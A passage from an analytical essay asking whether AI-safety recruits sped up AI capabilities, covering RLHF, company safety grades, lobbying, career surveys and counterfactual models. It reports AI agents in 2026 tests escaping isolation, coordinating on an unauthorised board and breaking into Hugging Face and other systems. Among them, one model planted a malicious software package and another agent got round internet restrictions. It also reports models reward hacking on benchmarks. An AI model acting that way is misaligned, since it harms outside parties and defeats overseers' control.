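Developers have since added other methods to RLHF. Anthropic began having AI models make many of the comparisons, guided by written principles, which reduces the need for human labellers. For mathematics and programming, companies now also use reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a person, checks the answers. These methods have made models far more capable, but people still have to judge the many tasks whose results no program can check, which Christiano's longer-term proposals were meant to address.

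He hoped that having RLHF early would let researchers start on those proposals sooner. In his exchange with Habryka, he said this had gone worse than he expected. Debate and similar methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had thought, and most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3. Researchers could instead have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with small models. He said he found this the most compelling argument against his work's impact.

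RLHF gave researchers real examples of a model exploiting its reward, and practice in turning an alignment idea into a working system. Christiano still thinks these benefits made the work worthwhile. He also thinks critics are wrong to focus on RLHF, and that there is a stronger argument that people worried about safety did harm by helping to train large language models in the first place.

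## Comparisons between companies: what safety-minded staff changed

Safety-motivated recruits may have made the companies that hired them more careful, whatever they added to capabilities. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's plans in 2015, gave an early full statement of this defence in 2022. Readers kept asking him why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He replied that shaming AI companies would do most damage to those most susceptible to shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if they slowed down, less worried companies like Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, then added a third option, China in 2048. He also thought that in a quarrel, safety researchers would lose access to the newest models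 and the goodwill of the ordinary AI researchers they hoped to win over.

Alexander made up the dates, and he admitted that the real delay might be thirty years, long enough to transform alignment research. His argument therefore depends on how much safer the careful builder is and how many years sooner superintelligence arrives because of its involvement. Suppose Facebook would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence in 2040, OpenAI's greater care would cut that to 30%, and each extra year of alignment research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. Facebook's risk would fall to about 33% by 2044, which is still higher than OpenAI's in 2040, but by 2048 it would be about 27%, and waiting would be safer. With these invented numbers, OpenAI's extra care reduces the risk as much as about five and a half years of delay would.

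Comparing companies can help estimate how much safety-minded staff affect a company's care, but not how many years were lost. If such staff make a company more careful, companies with more of them should test their models more, disclose more, hold back more when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and push harder for rules.

### Grades for nine companies

Nobody publishes a count of how many employees at each company fear AI. The nearest substitute is "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter from July 2026 in which employees asked for ways to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared. Google and Meta employ many times more people than Anthropic, so the companies differ much more in the share of staff who signed than in the number.

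The most detailed grading of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its latest edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, including a survey that five of them answered. The institute sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

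| Company | Signatures, 28 July | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 191 (all of Google) | 2.01 | C+ | D | 40 |
| Meta | 62 | 1.32 | D+ | F | 9 |

The overall scores are in the same order as the signatures. There are 24 ways to rank four companies, so chance would produce this match about 4% of the time. This mildly supports Alexander's argument, although someone free to choose among 37 indicators could find other orders.

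Anthropic received the same letter grades as OpenAI in risk assessment and existential safety, the two domains most relevant to extinction risk. Its lead comes from governance, its safety framework, current harms and information sharing. Its best grade was a B+ for information sharing, so openness explains some of the lead. Without that domain, the letter grades average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, which leaves the order unchanged.

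Openness probably affects the grades in the other domains too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume companies' official reports are true. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, also led the first funding round of Anthropic, the winner. Outside experts set the grades, and some of their comments on Anthropic are scathing, but the institute chose both the experts and the indicators.

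xAI is the worst fit for the argument. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other chief executive, and two of xAI's other co-founders signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Yet xAI scored 0.65, a failing grade, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Meta scored twice as high, although Mark Zuckerberg and his former chief scientist had publicly played down the danger. A founder's fear does not seem to make a company careful if few of the people working there have the job of acting on it.

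### Testing, behaviour and research

Anthropic does not clearly test more than OpenAI, which came slightly ahead in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and used more outside testers. Reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research or scheme against their developers, but one noted that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

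Independent tests of the models themselves avoid the problem of rewarding disclosure. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's two best models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newest models did best on a different test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the model reads.

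In Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, which fits the idea that safety-minded staff matter. But customers also dislike models that cheat, so a company could fix the problem for commercial reasons. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker itself and controls its findings.

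Anthropic published 11 safety papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Over the same period OpenAI went from 12 to 9, Google DeepMind from 11 to 9, and Meta from 5 to 1, so the total for the four companies was 39 in both years. Paper counts are crude, because they treat important and minor results alike, but this is what one would expect if researchers were moving between companies and taking their work with them. Jan Leike, who took over OpenAI's alignment team in 2021, signed the July letter as an employee of Anthropic. A company that hires safety researchers from its rivals will look more careful than they do, even if the industry as a whole does no more safety research than before.

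### Safety frameworks spread, then weakened

Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, and by 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks of their own. This is good evidence for Amodei's hope that one careful company can raise the standards of the others. But governments deserve some of the credit, because they collected companies' promises to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Future of Life Institute also connects the latest round of updates to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

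Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If other companies raised their standards because Anthropic did, they may also follow it in lowering them, but all four were under the same commercial pressure and might have weakened their pledges anyway.

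No company's framework has persuaded the reviewers that it could control a superintelligent system, either. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, more or less agrees. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Safety-minded staff have made Anthropic more candid than most of its rivals about this unsolved problem.

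### Who lobbies for rules

The companies differ most clearly in politics. The Future of Life Institute tracked their positions on several American laws:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, safety requirements (2024) | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53, transparency (2025) | Endorsed | No public position | Trade group opposed | No public position |
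| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Warned against state rules | Supported |
| Illinois's SB 315, frontier AI safety (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed |

Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI guardrails. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped start a rival group, Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including compulsory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused it of working in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

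Anthropic's beliefs explain its support for AI safety bills better than commercial self-interest does. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, says big companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But Google and Meta could afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic, and they or their trade groups fought the same bills. This difference in lobbying is the best evidence that safety-minded people change what a company does. Their influence has limits even in lobbying. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it would have preferred a federal law.

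### Holding back

Anthropic also refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. When journalists later asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's staff could get the company to refuse some uses, but they could not track how customers used the model.

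Governments were responsible for some of the caution in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to it, then in June publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend Fable 5. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked it to. Treating every restricted release as a sign of a careful company would therefore credit staff with decisions that officials made.

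### When the agents broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, taking actions on their own, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

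Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident happened before any product release, a stage that OpenAI's outside testers had largely missed with its previous flagship model.

Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade, was no faster to disclose its own incidents. The three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model and went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company had taken up to three months to tell the public that its models had broken into other people's systems. A malicious package that Mythos 5 had put into a public library of Python software ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

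Anthropic paused only its outside cybersecurity tests and some of its training. OpenAI went further:

- OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- After another agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported.
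- OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

OpenAI paused more than Anthropic did, although it has the lower grade and fewer signatories. This does not make it the more careful company, because it also had the larger accident, and a pause after a failure depends on how bad the failure was as well as how cautious the managers are. The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its big training run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, on the day Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

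Much less evidence is available about Google and Meta. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model that month. Both decisions were about when and to whom to release a product, so they are weak evidence of how either company would handle a break-in by its own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic look worse partly because outsiders know more about what went wrong there.

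### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter appeared on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported, which is less than the call to slow down described in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Their stated reason was that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research and could not predict how much this would speed up progress.

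On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter. Nearly half were from Anthropic, and 267 signed anonymously. The software developer Simon Willison later put the count at 1,324. Mowshowitz, who thought it the most important open letter in years, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Many of the people who built the technology signed, including Amodei, Kaplan and Clark of Anthropic, Leike, and John Schulman, who is now at Thinking Machines. Jacob Coxon also signed. Six weeks later he resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

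A letter like this would have been hard to imagine if everyone building frontier AI had been indifferent to the danger, but it committed nobody to anything. The Future of Life Institute had already noted that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a pause only if other well-resourced companies, in both China and America, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

Governments have done little of what the signatories asked. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in early September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. After a summit later that month, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The dialogue could become the international effort the letter described, but the next day Donald Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to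 the Associated Press. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

### Careful people in a race they helped start

Safety-minded staff may not have caused even the clear differences between companies, because a company that is already careful attracts careful people. Anthropic's founders might have supported SB 53 even with an ordinary workforce. A better test would follow one company as its safety-minded staff joined or left while its leaders and market stayed the same, but departures rarely happen that way. When Amodei's group left OpenAI, for example, the company was also turning to commercial products, so either change could explain what it did next.

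A deeper problem with Alexander's comparison between OpenAI and Facebook is that Meta's conduct today is a poor guide to what Facebook would have done if safety-motivated people had stayed out of AI development. He partly recognised this, writing in the same essay that safety proponents had founded the best AI companies and that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. Before ChatGPT, Facebook's researchers asked for enough computing power to match GPT-3 and did not get it. Meta also wrote its safety framework after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Without those companies to compete with and copy, Meta might have been less careful with advanced AI, but it might also have taken years longer to build any.

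## Career data and surveys: how many recruits went where

The influential careers of Amodei, Christiano and Irving cannot show how often people who enter the field to reduce risk end up advancing capabilities. The best counts of all entrants come from programmes that train newcomers. One of these, MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, after OpenAI had released GPT-3 and Amodei's group had left to start Anthropic. No comparable dataset covers people who entered between 2010 and 2020, so the figures below describe a later generation than the recruits critics usually name.

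### Graduates of the training programmes

In 2022 a group in Cambridge ran an introductory alignment course with a curriculum by Richard Ngo. It accepted 342 people, only 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. The organisers later looked up every participant online and sent a survey in January 2024. They found 123 people (37%) working on safety more or less full time. Of the 105 newcomers among them, 20 had other career plans, or none, when they applied, and the organisers believed most of those 20 would not have entered the field without the course. They did not report how many of the remaining 219 participants had gone into capabilities work.

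The Cambridge reading groups grew into BlueDot Impact, which says it has trained more than 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. It says hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. That total includes people at two companies that build frontier models and at a public body that tests them, and BlueDot does not separate safety staff from other staff.

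MATS asked about capabilities work when it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid-2024. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only 1.4% chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". About a fifth did none of these, including a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

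*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, covering technical research, policy and journalism. Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety. In reply to a reader's question about frontier labs, he estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab but not on its safety teams.

| Group | When counted | People covered | Safety work | Capabilities work | Neither, or unknown |
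|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge alignment course, 2022 | Early 2024 | All 342 accepted | 37% | Not reported | 63%, including any capabilities work |
| First four MATS programmes | Early to mid-2024 | 72 (46% of alumni) | 78% | 1.4% | About 21% |
| Nine fellowships | About 2025 | 647 profiles | About 80% | At most about 4.5% | About 15% |

Clay calls his employment figures directional, and 80% may be too high. He found people through LinkedIn, where those who have left the field may not list an old fellowship. He also included current fellows, who are in AI safety by definition, and relied partly on his own judgment to decide who counted as working in the field. The 4.5% is also hard to interpret. It would include a lab's lawyers and recruiters, who do not make models more capable, but it averages technical programmes with ones that train policy staff and journalists. If all 30 people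 in that figure had come from the three mainly technical programmes, MATS, Apart and PIBBS, they would make up about 10% of those programmes' 301 alumni.

Broader surveys are even less useful for counting how many recruits went where. Many safety-motivated recruits come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About 3,500 people answered its 2022 community survey, but anyone in the movement could take it, so it has no meaningful response rate. Its published results also do not separate people working on AI safety from those working on capabilities. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has said that more than 3,000 people reported significantly changing their career plans because of its work. That count covers every cause it recommends, and a changed plan may never lead to a job.

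### How one person becomes 15%

The 1.4% in the MATS survey represents one person. Two more alumni from the same programmes said they worked on capabilities, but they replied too late to be included in the statistics. Adding them gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS warns that this figure would be misleading because it leaves out several other people who replied late.

A version of the survey that MATS published on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the three jobs. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third worked at an incubator on "AI safety-boosting startups", which many people would not call capabilities work.

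People who did not reply could change the result much more. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and 83 of them are missing from the figures. Capabilities work may be more common among these 83 than among those who replied, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. If one in ten of them does such work, that would add about eight people to the count.

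Some alignment staff also do work that ends up in products. About 35 respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control. Suppose 12 of them use human feedback to make commercial models follow instructions better. The many critics who consider RLHF capabilities work would count those 12 as working on capabilities.

| Who counts as doing capabilities work | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The one person in the published statistics | 1 of 72 | 1.4% |
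| Also the two late replies | 3 of 74 | 4.1% |
| Also one in ten of the 83 people who never appear | 11 of 157 | 7% |
| Also 12 alignment staff whose work goes into products | 23 of 157 | 15% |

The last figure is about ten times the first, although nobody in the example has changed jobs. If all 83 missing alumni worked on capabilities, the share would be 55%. The survey alone cannot rule that out, but Clay's profiles make anything close to it very unlikely.

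Later evidence suggests that 1.4% was too low. In MATS's longer-run career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by about eight to one. MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures cover the same people, roughly 10% work on capabilities.

A further survey in late 2025 drew replies from 123 MATS alumni, who were disproportionately engaged and successful, according to an analysis of the results. For one group of 18, the analysis lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so its categories must overlap heavily and cannot be used to work out how many people do capabilities work.

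For the history of OpenAI, a survey's choice of categories matters more than its response rate. A 2019 survey of OpenAI's safety researchers would probably have found almost all of them doing alignment research, even though they helped enlarge GPT-2 and developed RLHF for language models that year. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, goes further in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He says "all safety work is capabilities work" because making a system go where people want also makes them want it to go faster. He may be right, but his definition puts everyone in the same category, so it can't help anyone choose between jobs.

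### A small field beside a large one

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the field's size by listing organisations and adding up their full-time-equivalent staff. It estimates that technical safety research grew from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and other safety work, such as policy, from about 100 to 500. Readers pointed out missing organisations, so the 2025 total of 1,100 is probably too low.

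The Cambridge course's 37% figure looks unusual. If 37% of BlueDot's 7,000 graduates had gone into AI safety, that would be about 2,600 people, more than twice the estimated size of the whole field. The 2022 Cambridge course probably attracted more committed people, and some later BlueDot students took biosecurity courses instead. Most people who take an introductory course evidently do not go on to work in AI safety full time.

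The labs do not publish comparable counts of their safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Signatures on the 2026 letter cannot replace staff counts because they show people's concerns rather than the work they do.

Defenders of the training programmes argue that losing some graduates to capabilities work is worthwhile because the safety field is small. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sends 500 graduates to each expands the capabilities workforce by 5% and the safety workforce by 50%, reducing the ratio between them from 10:1 to 7:1. Some in the field think one more safety researcher could offset up to 100 more capabilities researchers of average ability.

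By that standard, every programme with published figures does far more good than harm. But the standard is based on the assumptions that the people who switch are average and that each extra safety researcher does useful work. It would have worked poorly for OpenAI in 2019, where Amodei had far more influence than an average researcher.

### People who moved

A survey records where people work at one time, so a count taken in 2019 would have missed recruits who later took their knowledge of frontier models to groups that now check the labs' work. Christiano was at OpenAI in 2019. By 2022 he was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded, and in 2024 he was in the American government as head of safety at its AI Safety Institute. Irving left DeepMind for the British equivalent. Beth Barnes, who had helped suggest WebGPT, left OpenAI and later founded METR.

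A database with one entry per person would misrepresent most of John Schulman's career. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment, and about six months later joined Thinking Machines, a new company building its own models.

The most controversial recent move came from Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, and the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, which aims eventually to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks such as programming and are scored on the results. Labs use environments like these for reinforcement learning, so this is capabilities work. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize had been working with Anthropic.

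Many people in AI safety were angry because Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch and because they had relied on Epoch for neutral evidence about the speed of AI progress. The founders' work there had given them an unusually good understanding of what was holding AI back. Their investors included Jeff Dean of Google and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Mechanize is nevertheless weak evidence that careers in AI risk backfire. Barnett had argued against an indefinite pause in AI development in a 2023 essay, so he, at least, was not reversing a belief that AI should slow down when he helped found the company. Several larger firms were selling training environments by 2025, so it is doubtful that Mechanize advanced AI much. The case is better evidence that money given to reduce AI risk can pay for expertise that is later used for capabilities work, whatever the person's motives.

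### What eleven experts advised

Someone deciding whether to take a capabilities job must predict their own effect, and experts disagree about how to do that. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take such a job, and eleven answered. Three were firmly against it, with few exceptions, two were sceptical by default, four approved under certain conditions, and two were broadly in favour. These counts are a rough reading of long answers, and they do not represent the field as a whole, because 80,000 Hours deliberately chose people with a range of views.

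One opponent argued that some alignment problems take a long time to solve however capable the available models are. Suppose a problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or ten years with one, and humanity could survive only five years after building the first AGI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If capabilities work shortened those ten years, each year removed would leave another twentieth of the problem unsolved.

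This expert made an exception for careful teams that keep capabilities research strictly private. Another opponent thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models openly or make AI companies look profitable, but thought working at a company could be acceptable if it stayed behind the frontier and kept its research closed. Both objected more to spreading knowledge of capabilities than to having it, so by their standard GPT-3 was worse than the unreleased first version of Claude.

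A supporter pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only one part in 6,000. The supporter thought the recruit's influence on colleagues, and the chance to learn skills that safety research might need later, would easily outweigh that. An opponent assumed instead that AI is a small field in which a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress. One in 6,000 is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary graduate but far too low for Amodei or Radford, and many people cannot tell in advance which they will resemble.

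A recruit's role can suggest how much they add to capabilities. One expert favoured junior technical jobs, because a beginner learns a lot and contributes little to capabilities, and warned against raising money or generating publicity for a lab unless the recruit really trusted it. Another would take a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. But people with enough power to change a company's direction can also do the most to speed it up.

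Several answers discussed how the job might change recruits. One expert warned that someone might join a lab to gain skills, make friends, and come to believe that the risk was overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Another had noticed that people at such labs tended to think alignment would be fairly easy, and suspected motivated reasoning and social pressure. A supporter of lab jobs advised recruits to spend 5% of their working time questioning the company's actions and to avoid any financial situation that would make it hard to leave. No career dataset measures these changes of belief, so a person who stopped worrying about AI risk but stayed on an alignment team would still count as a success.

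The most unusual proposal came from an expert who would judge a job by its effect on trust between companies. The expert thought capabilities work at a large lab was worthwhile for someone who could honestly reduce by 1% the lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too little. Trust between labs may well matter for a coordinated slowdown, but nobody can measure it this precisely. The expert advised people who could not judge such social effects to avoid capabilities research.

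### The job board

80,000 Hours used these answers to help write its review of working at leading AI companies, which said a lab job could be the best option for some readers and very harmful for others. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the review, later defended the charity's job listings to a critic who thought even safety research at the labs did net harm. He replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some people "even in non-safety roles", and that the job board listed only jobs consistent with the review.

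In July 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, a LessWrong post called on the charity to stop listing the company's jobs. Another critic had complained that the job board mentioned OpenAI's safety roles without warning newcomers about the company's conduct. The job board's manager replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, but he kept some safety and security roles because he saw the board as a list of useful jobs, not an endorsement of employers.

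In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AGI. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd has since argued, in an interview about his new careers book, that AI research could be automated within a few years. He also said people without a technical background could help in a surprisingly wide range of ways, which gives readers more alternatives to working at a frontier lab. The charity has moved from asking whether capabilities jobs are acceptable to steering many more people towards AI in general. It has not published how many of its readers took lab jobs or what they did there.

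### Nobody recorded why they joined

None of these datasets records whether people entered AI because they feared a catastrophe. Signing up for a safety course suggests some concern, but MATS also helps people get good jobs. In its late 2025 survey, 30 people said the programme had strengthened their CVs and 32 said it had improved their skills. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. This suggests that money was not their main reason, but ambition could explain it equally well.

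Even a well-measured rate is hard to use without knowing why people joined the fellowships. If all of Clay's 30 people at frontier labs had joined to prevent a catastrophe, they would all fit the critics' description. If 20 had always wanted a lab job and saw a fellowship as a way in, only ten would fit. The programmes could still bear some responsibility for the other 20, but only if those people would not have reached a lab without a fellowship. One MATS participant, who would probably not have gone into technical research otherwise, was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

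The programmes' data don't include people who read a book about AI risk and went straight to a lab. The Cambridge course came closest to solving these problems, because it kept its applicants' original career plans and compared them with what they did two years later. It would only have needed to ask two more questions, namely why they wanted to work on AI and whether their current job made models more capable.

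## Counterfactual models: how much sooner AI arrived

Even a complete count of recruits in capabilities jobs would not settle link 3, because it would not show how much later AI would have arrived without them. That delay can't be observed, so any estimate has to come from a counterfactual model. The estimate depends heavily on whether the model removes one engineer, one founder, or everyone who worried about AI.

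### An ordinary hire

For someone who takes a normal job at a frontier lab, a simple model is:

months gained = (1 − r) × e × T / N

N is the number of people already doing capabilities work, T is how many months the recruit stays, and r is the chance that someone equally good would have done the work anyway. The last input, e, is how strongly progress responds to extra labour. If e is 0.3, a 10% larger workforce makes progress about 3% faster. The value of e is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips.

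Suppose r is 0.7, e is 0.3, T is 24 months and N is 5,000. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of r or e for AI research. One more person makes the workforce 0.02% larger, which makes progress 0.006% faster. Over two years, that brings AI forward by about 63 minutes. But there was a 70% chance someone else would have done the same work, so the expected speedup is 30% of 63 minutes, or about 19 minutes.

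The estimated effect is still small under much less favourable assumptions. If nobody would have replaced the recruit, progress rose in proportion to labour, and only 1,000 people in the world contributed to it, the recruit would have made AI arrive about 17 and a half hours sooner.

In this model, r has to be the chance that the whole field would have had an equivalent worker without the recruit. This is lower than the chance that one lab would have filled the job, so it is easy to set r too high by considering only that lab. The lab may be nearly certain that it could have hired the runner-up instead, but if the runner-up then joins a rival lab, the field still has one more person than it would have had.

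### A founder

Suppose a founder starts a lab that makes an important advance. Without her, another group was equally likely to have made it at the same time or a year later. On average, she brought progress forward by six months, about as much as 14,000 of the ordinary hires combined.

If warnings about AI risk sent 1,000 people into capabilities work and one of them was this founder, she would account for 93% of the total speed-up. The other 999 would together bring AI forward by about 13 days, or 19 minutes each. The average across all 1,000 would be 4.7 hours. Founders like her would account for more than half of the speed-up if they made up more than about one in 14,000 recruits.

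Surveys of fellowship alumni are therefore an unreliable way to estimate the total. If one recruit in 1,000 is such a founder, a survey with 72 replies has only a 7% chance of including one. A programme could report almost no harm for many years and then find that one graduate's effect had outweighed everyone else's.

The six-month figure is illustrative, like the other inputs. Estimates for real founders can't simply be added up, because OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind, or Anthropic without OpenAI.

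Many real people fall between the two cases. Christiano attributes a few days of acceleration to his own work. If that means three days, his effect would equal that of about 230 ordinary hires.

### Would someone else have done it?

Google's work is the best evidence that other people could have built a chatbot. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT, in 2017. The company announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021. Neither project grew out of AI safety research. Google kept both from general release, and two of the engineers behind them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to start Character.AI. Their company opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT was released.

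So the technology did not depend on people who feared AI, though the boom may have. Google had a working chatbot for years but did not release one widely until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. Character.AI had released a chatbot that attracted many users without causing the same alarm at Google. A counterfactual model therefore needs separate dates for when someone could have built the system, when someone would have released it, and when rivals would have started spending heavily in response.

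Karen Hao's claim that the race could only have started at OpenAI is mainly about spending. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however good, would have received $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and be used for.

Ngo replies that falling chip prices would eventually have let someone else do it, but the delay could still have been long. Suppose training a model like GPT-3 cost $5 million in 2020, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. The price would fall to $1 million after about four and a half years, and to $100,000, which a university group might be able to afford, after about 11 years. Better algorithms would shorten both waits.

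Google and Facebook could easily have afforded $5 million in 2020, but neither had a leader convinced enough to spend it on one model. Cheaper chips reduce the conviction needed by making the experiment less expensive, but nobody can calculate when a sceptical executive would have changed his mind. Hao is probably right that the race would have started later without OpenAI, but the claim that it would never have started is probably wrong.

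#### When the replacements share your worries

*What just happened?* raises a more awkward problem for the argument that someone else would have done the same work. Alignment researchers also built ChatGPT's closest rivals, at Anthropic and DeepMind, and Ngo points out that they were justifying their work with the same argument. He calls this a colossal coordination failure at the very least.

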